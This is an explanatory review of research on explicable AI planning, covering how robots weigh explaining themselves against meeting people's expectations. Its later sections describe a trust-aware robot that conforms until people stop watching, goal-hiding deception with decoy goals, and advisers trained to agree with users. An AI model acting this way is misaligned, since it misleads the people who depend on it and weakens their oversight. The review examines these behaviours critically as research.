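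The researchers tested the search on standard planning problems, using human models with parts randomly deleted. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences each, the smallest explanation contained two or three facts, and the longer-lasting kind contained three to five. In a set of delivery problems with five differences, the smallest explanation contained four or five facts, so the agent had to tell the person about all or nearly all of the differences. The search also slows down quickly as the number of differences grows. On the block problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, but between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

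There may be several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. If the hall has both a locked door and a wet floor, either fact is enough to rule out that route, but a colleague about to walk that way would probably rather hear about the door.

The method corrects only what the person knows, and assumes that they can work out the best plan as well as the planner can.

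### Trading a worse plan for a shorter explanation

The search above explains a plan that the agent has already chosen. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, choose the plan and the explanation together. Their agent minimises

(number of facts told) + w · (extra cost of the plan)

where the extra cost is how much more the plan costs than the agent's best one. The chosen plan must be one of the cheapest in the person's corrected model. The researchers call the weight α, but it works in the opposite direction to the reconciliation weight, so readers can't compare the two values directly. A high w makes the agent keep to its efficient plan and explain more.

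The agent again searches through corrected versions of the human's model. It finds the best plan in each version and scores it with the formula, stopping when it reaches a version whose best plan is also best for the agent. It then picks the version with the lowest score. Since w affects only the scoring, the agent can search once and rescore the results if, for example, its radio link gets worse.

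Suppose the courier doesn't accept ties, so its route has to look strictly best to the colleague.

| Route | Facts told | Extra minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 3 | 3w |
| Courtyard | 1 (the hall takes 9) | 1 | 1 + w |
| Tunnel | 2 (the tunnel takes 6, the hall 9) | 0 | 2 |

If w is below 0.5, the robot takes the hall and says nothing. Between 0.5 and 1, it tells its colleague that the hall takes nine minutes, then goes through the courtyard. Above 1, it gives both facts and takes the tunnel. If the robot accepted ties, one fact would justify the tunnel and the robot would never use the courtyard.

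Sometimes the agent has to explain something whatever it does. In one rescue example, rubble has blocked the route that the commander expects the robot to take. The robot can clear a different passage, which is slow but requires it to report only the blockage. Or it can take a newly opened route, which requires it to report three changes to the map.

The later version, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (2019), says that the cost of an explanation should cover both sending and understanding it, and estimates this cost by counting the facts in the explanation. This is crude, since some facts are much harder to understand than others.

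### How people used the explanations

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the trade-off with 27 people, who played the commander of a rescue robot. Each participant saw 12 maps that might be outdated, each with a proposed route, and had to say whether the route was the best one. Participants earned 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. Explanations appeared as changes to the participant's map.

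| Type of plan | Average cost to the robot | Average facts in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 |
| Explicable | 16 | None |

Explaining one fact saved the robot 7.5 units on average compared with saying nothing, while explaining another 1.5 facts saved only 3 more. This comparison is rough because the averages come from partly different maps.

Participants asked for explanations less often when the route was the best one on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. The scoring encouraged this because a right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so an explanation was worth requesting if it raised the chance of being right by just over 7 percentage points. Some people asked far more readily than others, which suggests that an agent should adjust w to the person.

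They asked about balanced routes roughly as often as about the robot's best routes, since both looked wrong on the uncorrected map. A balanced plan therefore gave them less to read without giving them fewer reasons to ask. (The reported counts are puzzling. The researchers mention 382 cases that needed explanations, but 27 people with 12 maps each would produce only 324 cases altogether.)

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) appears to describe the same 27 people. It reports that most of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. Participants also did well when the explanation showed only that a route would work, so they weren't just assuming that every explained route was the best.

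The same team asked 22 other people to write explanations for a teammate with a faulty map. The 12 who had no length limit mostly listed every difference between the maps. The 10 who had to be brief mostly gave the smallest set of differences that was sufficient, much as the algorithm would. In both groups, more people thought map corrections were necessary than thought they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words.

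Some writers left out facts that their teammate could infer by watching. For example, a teammate who sees the robot drive through a corridor that the map shows as blocked will realise that the corridor is clear.

### Messages as steps in the plan

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) builds this kind of inference into the plan itself. The planner records each fact about the world twice, once according to the robot's information and once according to what the person believes. It also tracks what the person believes about the robot's actions. A message is an action with a cost, and it changes only the person's beliefs. A physical action changes the world and can change the person's beliefs too. The robot may use an action only if it would work in the robot's model and the person also believes it would work.

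An ordinary planning program can then choose both the robot's actions and its messages, so the plan includes its own explanation. In the rescue example, an ordinary move has a cost of 10. When a message costs 1, the robot sends two, reporting one open passage and one blocked passage, and takes its best route. When a message costs 100, it reports only the blocked passage and takes a longer route through a door that the commander thinks is locked. It doesn't need to mention the lock, because the commander will see the door open.

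The basic version checks only that the person thinks the plan will work. The courier's colleague already believes all three routes lead to the office, so the robot could take the tunnel without explanation and leave them wondering why. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore add a test that the plan is also optimal in the person's updated model. In a softer version, the agent is penalized if its plan fails this test. The rescue robot then takes the route through the door and sends no message.

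The method assumes that the person and the robot agree on what actions cost, so it doesn't directly fit a colleague who is wrong about how long actions take. It would fit a colleague who thinks the robot can't open the tunnel doors. Seeing the robot open them once would correct that mistake, but the colleague would have to be there.

The researchers tested the new planner on 75 standard problems rather than in a new study with people. It solved 39, while a simplified version of the earlier search solved 22. The researchers also point out that the earlier search can miss the optimal combination of plan and explanation, because it considers only one optimal plan for each corrected model.

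### When a message is worth its cost

With the reconciliation weight α at 0.5, the courier's options have these totals, where m is the cost of the message in minutes:

| Option | Total |
|---|---|
| Tunnel, unexplained | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Courtyard | 7 + 1 = 8 |
| Hall | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| Tunnel, explained | 6 + m |

Once the colleague knows that the tunnel takes six minutes, taking it no longer seems to waste time, so the penalty disappears. Explaining is better if the message takes less than two minutes in total, including the colleague's time to read it and get back to work and any delay to the robot. For a single trip, a message that takes more than three minutes is never worthwhile, however large α is, because taking the hall instead of the tunnel would add only three minutes.

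Explaining is more worthwhile when the work is repeated. If the colleague remembers the message, the robot needs to send it only once and saves two minutes on every trip compared with the courtyard. Over ten trips, the message could take as long as 20 minutes and still break even. A demonstration might also work. If the colleague times one unexplained trip through the tunnel and believes the result, the total for two tunnel trips is 15 (9 for the first and 6 for the second), compared with 16 for two trips through the courtyard.

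Urgency can favour either meeting the expectation or explaining. Explaining delays the parcel if the robot has to wait for its colleague to read the message, but not if it can send the message on the way. If the expected route would make an urgent parcel late, the robot may do best to take the tunnel and explain afterwards. The colleague will still be surprised this time, but the explanation can prevent surprise the next time.

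Acting as expected is better when the person has no attention to spare for an explanation, as a commander directing a whole rescue operation might not. It may also be the only option when the agent has no way to talk or has a poor connection, for example when a robot is inside a collapsed building.

A mixture of meeting expectations and explaining changes suits an agent that has changed a lot at once. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot with a large software update could reveal a few new abilities at a time and otherwise behave as before. It would be less efficient for a while, but its users would have less to learn each day.

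### Changing the workplace

People can change the environment where a robot works instead of having the robot adapt or explain itself on every job. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, weigh the one-off cost of such a change against the surprise it prevents and its effect on the robot's own costs. They assume surprise fades with repetition. If each repetition matters 90% as much as the one before, ten surprises together count about as much as 6.5 first-time surprises.

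In a simulated restaurant, the program added no barriers when the robot would serve a customer only once. When the robot would serve the same customer up to ten times, the program added barriers that led the customer to expect the robot's roundabout route.

Instead of changing the expectation, a designer can make the expected route faster. If automatic doors cut the courier's time through the hall from nine minutes to six, its lowest total without an explanation would fall from 8 to 6. Doors that cost the equivalent of 100 minutes would pay for themselves after 50 trips. A message would cost less but help only the people who received it, whereas the doors would also prevent surprise among visitors and new staff.

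A change to the workplace can also add work each time a task is done. In a simulated delivery task, people thought that a truck could be loaded wherever its driver was. The available changes made the driver get out before loading or unloading, which reduced surprise but added steps to every job. Over 50 repetitions, the program made no changes, because the extra steps kept adding up while the surprise faded.

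If surprise fades at the same rate for the courier's colleague, and the robot must take the same route every time without explaining it, the courtyard is best for up to 16 trips and the tunnel for 17 or more. But that rate is an assumption, and Kulkarni and colleagues tested their method only in simulation.

### Do agents that can talk still need to be explicable?

An agent built on a language model can write an explanation in seconds, but the person still has to read it and may not take it in. Being able to write explanations quickly therefore doesn't alone justify doing whatever is most efficient and explaining it.

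Suppose the colleague absorbs the message with probability r. If they don't, the tunnel still surprises them and the penalty of 3 remains. The expected total is

6 + m + 3 · (1 − r)

which is lower than the courtyard's 8 only if m is less than 3r − 1. Even a message that costs nothing has to get through more than a third of the time. One that costs half a minute has to get through more than half the time.

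People can learn from explanations, as participants who read documentation did in the 2025 experiment by Bowers and colleagues. But they read it before starting work, as part of the experiment. The experiment didn't test people in the middle of their own jobs, who may pay much less attention to an agent's fortieth message of the day.

Some joint work also moves too fast for messages. In the tea experiment, participants could tell which cup the robot was reaching for from its clearer motion, without having to read a message.

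Even an agent that explains a lot has to estimate what people expect, or it can't tell which of its actions need explaining. The 2025 method for belief-desire-intention robots uses such an estimate to choose what to explain, and model reconciliation needs a human's model to correct. If explanations take less effort to communicate, explaining will probably be the better choice more often, especially in repeated work with one person who has time to read. The reduced effort will help much less with passers-by, who never receive the explanations, or with a colleague who has stopped reading them.

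## When the person's expectation is mistaken

Acting on a mistaken expectation can be dangerous as well as slow. In the study of driving on sleet, most participants expected the car to brake, although braking could have caused a crash. An agent can correct such a belief before it acts if it has time to explain itself. Otherwise, an agent designed to be explicable has an incentive to do the dangerous thing, and the incentive grows as the reconciliation weight rises.

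### Limiting what the agent gives up

Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, criticise the weighted objective because its weight combines two quantities on different scales, so designers can't tell from it how bad a plan the agent may accept. In their example, a robot has to hand a box to a person at a table, who expects it to put the box down close by, next to a cup. The robot should do so if the cup is empty, but knocking over a full cup could cause an electric shock. The person may not see the difference, and a robot that gives their expectation enough weight will put the box next to the cup even when it is full.

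Their method replaces the weight with a limit. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value in the human's model, as long as its value in the agent's model is at least a fixed fraction δ of the best possible:

maximise V_H(π), subject to V_A(π) ≥ δ · V_A(π*) from every state

V is the expected total reward, π* is the agent's own best policy, and the designers set δ between 0 and 1. Because the limit applies from every state, the agent can't start well and then act recklessly later. The measure of explicability is the value in the human's model, which assumes that people are more likely to expect better plans.

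Suppose the courier earns 20 points for a delivery and loses one for every minute.

| Route | Value in the robot's model | Value in the human's model |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 14 | 8 |
| Courtyard | 13 | 12 |
| Hall | 11 | 14 |

With δ at 0.9, a route has to be worth at least 12.6 points in the robot's model. The hall is worth less than that, so the robot takes the courtyard because it looks better to the colleague than the tunnel. With δ at 0.75, the limit falls to 10.5 and the robot takes the hall. Suppose the hall floor is wet, which the colleague doesn't know, and the robot has a 10% chance of a fall that would leave it with −50 points. The hall is then worth only 4.9 points, which is below both limits. Under the weighted objective with the cost-difference distance, the robot would still cross the wet floor for any α above about 4.

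The effect of the fraction δ depends on where the designers set the zero point of the reward scale, which makes δ harder to interpret. If a delivery earned 100 points instead of 20, the dry hall would be worth 97% as much as the tunnel, and a δ of 0.9 would allow it, although neither route's travel time would have changed. If a delivery earned nothing, every route would have a negative value and even the tunnel would fail, since −6 is less than 0.9 · −6.

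Hanni and colleagues suggest that designers can often estimate δ from the task. On a small grid beside a cliff, the shortest path was worth 94 points and the longest safe detour 90, which gives a δ of 90/94, or about 0.957.

Finding the best policy within the limit is hard because a policy fixes an action for every state. The cliff grid has only 16 states with four possible moves in each, but that makes about 4.3 billion policies. The exact search starts from the agent's own best policy and changes one action at a time, always to one that is no better for the agent. Values therefore never rise along a branch, so the search can abandon it as soon as any state's value falls below the limit. The search keeps every policy that no other allowed policy beats in the human's model. There may be several, because one policy can be better from some starting points and worse from others. With δ at 0.9,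 the search examined about 149,000 policies on the cliff grid in 90 minutes on a laptop and found three such policies.

A greedy version examined 19 policies and took about a second. It starts from the same policy and adopts changes that look better to the person until the limit blocks any more. The researchers claim to prove that it always ends with one of the unbeaten policies, but it can use up the limit on a smaller gain. Suppose the best policy is worth 10 points and the agent may give up one. Giving up that point at one junction gains one point in the human's model, while giving it up at the next gains five. If the search tries the first junction first, it takes the smaller gain and stops, although the other choice would look better from both junctions.

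In one test, a physical robot had to bring a napkin to a diner who expected it beside her plate. A vase of water restricted the robot's arm, so its own best plan was to leave the napkin next to the vase, further away from her. With δ at 0.85, the robot drove closer to her and reached the plate from there. With δ at 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way first. Both plans met her expectation without reaching past the vase, but took some extra effort. The tests did not include people's ratings of how expected the behaviour looked.

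The looser limit allowed the robot to handle the hazard itself, which raises the question of whether the limit prevents unsafe behaviour. Hanni and colleagues assume that unsafe behaviour always has a low value. But a low value can also mean that the agent is slow, and behaviour with a high average value can still carry a small risk of disaster. If the penalty for a fall is 100 points, as on the cliff grid, a δ of 0.9 would allow an otherwise perfect path with almost a 5% chance of falling.

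Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, separate safety from task quality and extend the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Their agent maximises explicability subject to two limits:

expected task reward ≥ a set minimum

expected safety cost ≤ a set maximum

The method combines explicable policy search with constrained policy optimisation, which improves a policy in small steps. Before each step, the method estimates how changes to the policy would affect the objective and the limits, then picks the best change that should stay within the limits. If the policy has already broken a limit, the next step first tries to bring it back within that limit. This is meant to reduce risk during learning as well as afterwards, since a robot that practises near people could hurt them while it is still learning.

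The researchers tried the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards, and on a UR5 robot arm. They assumed what users would expect without asking any users. The safety limits apply to averages, so a single run can still exceed them.

Both methods assume the agent's model is correct wherever it differs from the person's. If the tunnel has flooded and the robot doesn't know, a δ of 0.95 would leave the tunnel as the robot's only permitted route and prevent it from doing what its colleague rightly expects.

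### Instructions based on a wrong picture of the agent

People also rely on their beliefs about an agent when they tell it what to do. Suppose the colleague writes the courier's scoring rule, with 20 points for a delivery and one point off for every minute. The colleague also has a delicate experiment in the tunnel and doesn't want anything to drive past it, but they don't mention this because they think the tunnel takes 12 minutes and the rule already keeps the robot out. The robot knows that the tunnel takes six minutes, so it follows the rule, drives through the tunnel and ruins the experiment without breaking any instruction.

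Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Expectation Alignment* that an agent in this position should aim for what the person wanted the rule to achieve. They use "expectation" to mean an outcome the person wants the agent to reach or avoid, not a prediction. Another colleague, with no experiment in the tunnel, might also predict that the robot will take the hall but wouldn't mind if it took the tunnel.

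They write each expectation as a set of states and a limit on how often the agent visits them. If x(s) is roughly how often a policy visits state s, with later visits counting for less, the first colleague's expectations are

x(office) > 0 and x(tunnel) = 0

A reward function seems good enough to a person if every policy they think it could produce meets their expectations in the human's model. It is misspecified if at least one of the best policies in the agent's model does not meet those expectations. The courier's scoring rule seems good enough to the person but is misspecified.

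The paper also argues that sometimes no reward function can both look right to the supervisor and make the agent act correctly. In its example, a supervisor wants an agent to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has confused the switches. The supervisor would therefore reject a reward that makes the agent press the correct switch and accept one that makes it press the other. This conflict arises only if the reward is for pressing a particular switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would meet both requirements, because the supervisor and the agent would each interpret it using their own model of the switches. The example therefore supports the paper's broader point that a desired outcome still makes sense when the person is wrong about the agent.

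People could simply list the outcomes they want. But Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that the list may be long, and that people may leave out states they think the agent could never reach. Their method therefore works backwards from the reward:

1. Find the best policies under the stated reward in the human's model.
2. Treat every state that none of them visits as one the person may want to avoid, and every state that all of them visit as one the person may want the agent to reach.
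3. Look for a policy in the agent's model that respects all these possible wishes.
4. If there isn't one, ask the person about the states that cause the conflict, and try again.

In the courier example, the hall satisfies every possible wish, so the robot takes it without asking. This protects the experiment but adds three minutes to each trip for the colleague who has no experiment. The method searches only for a policy that respects the wishes and doesn't compare it with faster ones. If the hall is closed, the robot has to ask whether it must go through the hall and whether it must avoid one of the other routes, and the two colleagues can then give different answers.

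In tests on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares, the method asked an average of 1.4 to about 14 questions per problem and took less than four minutes. An earlier method that also asks questions solved no problems within 30 minutes. The researchers also tried a simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as a clue to the person's real one. Its policies violated about one to six expectations on average. Because it can't ask questions, this comparison mainly shows that asking helps.

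The researchers answered the questions from a list of correct answers instead of asking people. A real colleague may not know whether it matters that the robot crosses a particular square, or may answer with a prediction instead of a wish. The method also needs an accurate copy of the human's model. (As printed, the condition for a state that the agent must reach is that it visits at least zero times, which every policy does. The condition needs a small positive minimum.)

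### An assistant that only agrees

An agent that gives advice can meet expectations too well. Advice that always matches what the person already thinks never surprises them, but it doesn't help them either.

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, argue that helping people and winning their trust require different advice. They assume that people ignore an AI when they are confident. When people are unsure, they follow it with probability r, which is the share of their confident cases in which the AI agreed with them. Their accuracy on unsure cases is then

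r · (AI's accuracy) + (1 − r) · (person's accuracy)

Suppose a person is right in 60% of the cases they are unsure about. An AI that is right in 90% of those cases, but agrees with only 60% of the person's confident judgements, raises the person's accuracy on the unsure cases to 78%. An AI that agrees with all the confident judgements, but is no better than the person on the unsure cases, leaves it at 60%. An AI that is right in 90% of the unsure cases and agrees with all the confident judgements would raise it to 90%.

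Amin and colleagues prove a theorem about how hard it is for one model to do both, using logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Let T be the increase in error on unsure cases for each unit by which a small adjustment reduces disagreement on confident ones. Then

T ≥ (λ/κ) · (d_c/d_a) · (−cos φ)

Here d_a is the distance between the model's settings and those of the best model for agreeing with the person, and d_c is the distance to those of the best model for helping. κ is 2α − 1, where α is the person's accuracy when confident, and λ depends on the curvature of the agreement error and the helping error. φ is the angle between the directions in which the two errors rise fastest. If these directions stay opposed as the model approaches the best one for agreeing, the increase in helping error per unit of agreement gained grows without limit. If the directions are similar, the right-hand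 side is negative and the theorem does not guarantee a conflict.

The conflict comes from the limits of the model, because the confident cases and the unsure cases are different cases. A sufficiently flexible model could agree on the former and be accurate on the latter. Amin and colleagues get this flexibility by training two models and showing the person the advice of whichever is more confident. With perfect switching, they prove that the combined error falls by at least

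κ · μ · p(1 − p) · D² / 2

where μ measures how quickly a model's error grows as its settings move away from the best ones, p is the share of confident cases, and D is the distance between the two models' settings. The gain is therefore likely to be greatest when both kinds of case are common and they need very different models.

The method was tested on photographs of five everyday objects, which people generally recognise, and five dog breeds, which people often confuse. The people were simulated using 4,644 labels that annotators had given to 500 images. Without help, they were right 65.1% of the time.

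| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to help in unsure cases | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, the more confident one advises | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The AI trained only to agree made the team less accurate than the person alone, because people came to trust it and it then gave them poor advice when they were unsure. The two-model version beat the best single model by 4.2 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 6% gain.

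The two-model AI would have done better alone, since the simulated people often ignored it when it was right. Amin and colleagues stopped training each model early, at roughly human accuracy, so some of the gain may come from having two models instead of one. The simulated people followed the same trust rule that the method assumes, so the test can't show whether real people would follow it.

The model that agrees learns to copy people's confident judgements, including the wrong ones. This does no harm in the simulation, because confident people there never listen to the AI. But a real doctor who is confidently wrong might listen to a warning, and an AI that agrees could instead make the doctor more confident.

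### When conforming misleads

An agent can strengthen a false belief without saying anything untrue. Suppose the courier's colleague thinks there is a 60% chance that their own times for the three routes are right and a 40% chance that the robot's are. If they expect the robot to be noisily rational, with β at 0.5 as before, one trip through the hall makes them 90% sure of their own times, and a second makes them 98% sure, even if the robot took the hall only to avoid surprising them.

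Kulkarni and colleagues recognised in 2016 that an explicable agent could deceive people by reinforcing their wrong expectations, and left the problem to future work. Sreedharan and colleagues have compared some explicable behaviour to a white lie. In their book, they write that white lies could improve a team's performance, but that it isn't clear whether we want AI agents to tell them. They put conforming to people's expectations and exploiting those expectations in the same category, because in both cases the agent works with the human's model as it stands.

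Whether conforming is deceptive depends largely on what the agent knows and what it is trying to do. If the courier shares its colleague's mistake about the hall, it isn't deceiving anyone. If it knows better and takes the hall to spare them a surprise, the false belief is a side effect, though one its designers could have foreseen. It is harder to excuse a robot that takes the hall to keep the false belief alive. The trust-aware robot, which does what people expect until they watch it less, comes close to this because it earns their trust with behaviour it plans to abandon. The courier is lying if its colleague asks whether the hall is the quickest route and it says yes, knowing that it isn't.

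A robot can use the same kind of planning for outright deception. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot that hides its goal from an adversary by choosing actions so that what the adversary sees fits at least k possible goals. An adversary who has the robot's program could run it for each goal and see which one produces the movements they observed. A more secure version therefore picks a decoy goal at random and uses it to plan what the adversary will see. Few people would object if the courier hid a valuable parcel's destination from a thief, but a colleague depends on the robot and hasn't agreed to be deceived.

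False beliefs are most harmful when people rely on them. Suppose the robot courier always takes the hall, where it succeeds 95% of the time. Its colleague learns to give it urgent parcels, which is sensible if the robot is more than 88% likely to succeed. Then the hall closes, and the robot has to cross the courtyard in the rain, where it succeeds only 60% of the time. With the point values used earlier for urgent parcels, handing one over now loses 30 points on average, while the colleague would lose 2 by carrying it on foot. If the robot had sometimes taken other routes, it would have surprised its colleague a few times, but the colleague might have learned where it often fails.

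There is little direct evidence on how often explicable behaviour leads to over-reliance. Amin and colleagues cite research showing that wrong beliefs about an AI's abilities can make people rely on it too much or too little. Most experiments on explicable plans asked observers for ratings, which can't reveal over-reliance. Sreedharan and colleagues mention a related danger in early versions of Tesla's Autopilot, which they say seemed to be designed as if drivers could return to full alertness whenever the system met a situation it couldn't handle.

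Perhaps the simplest remedy is for the agent to correct the false belief and then conform if the person still wants it to. Once the courier has said that the tunnel is quicker, its colleague can still ask it to use the hall, perhaps to hand it a second parcel on the way. Its trips through the hall then no longer mislead them. An agent that can't speak can correct the belief through its behaviour, like the taxi schedule in Hanni and Zhang's experiment that made people realise traffic was heavy. These remedies are less suitable for an assistant that agrees with people to win their trust, because telling them why it agrees would probably lose that trust.
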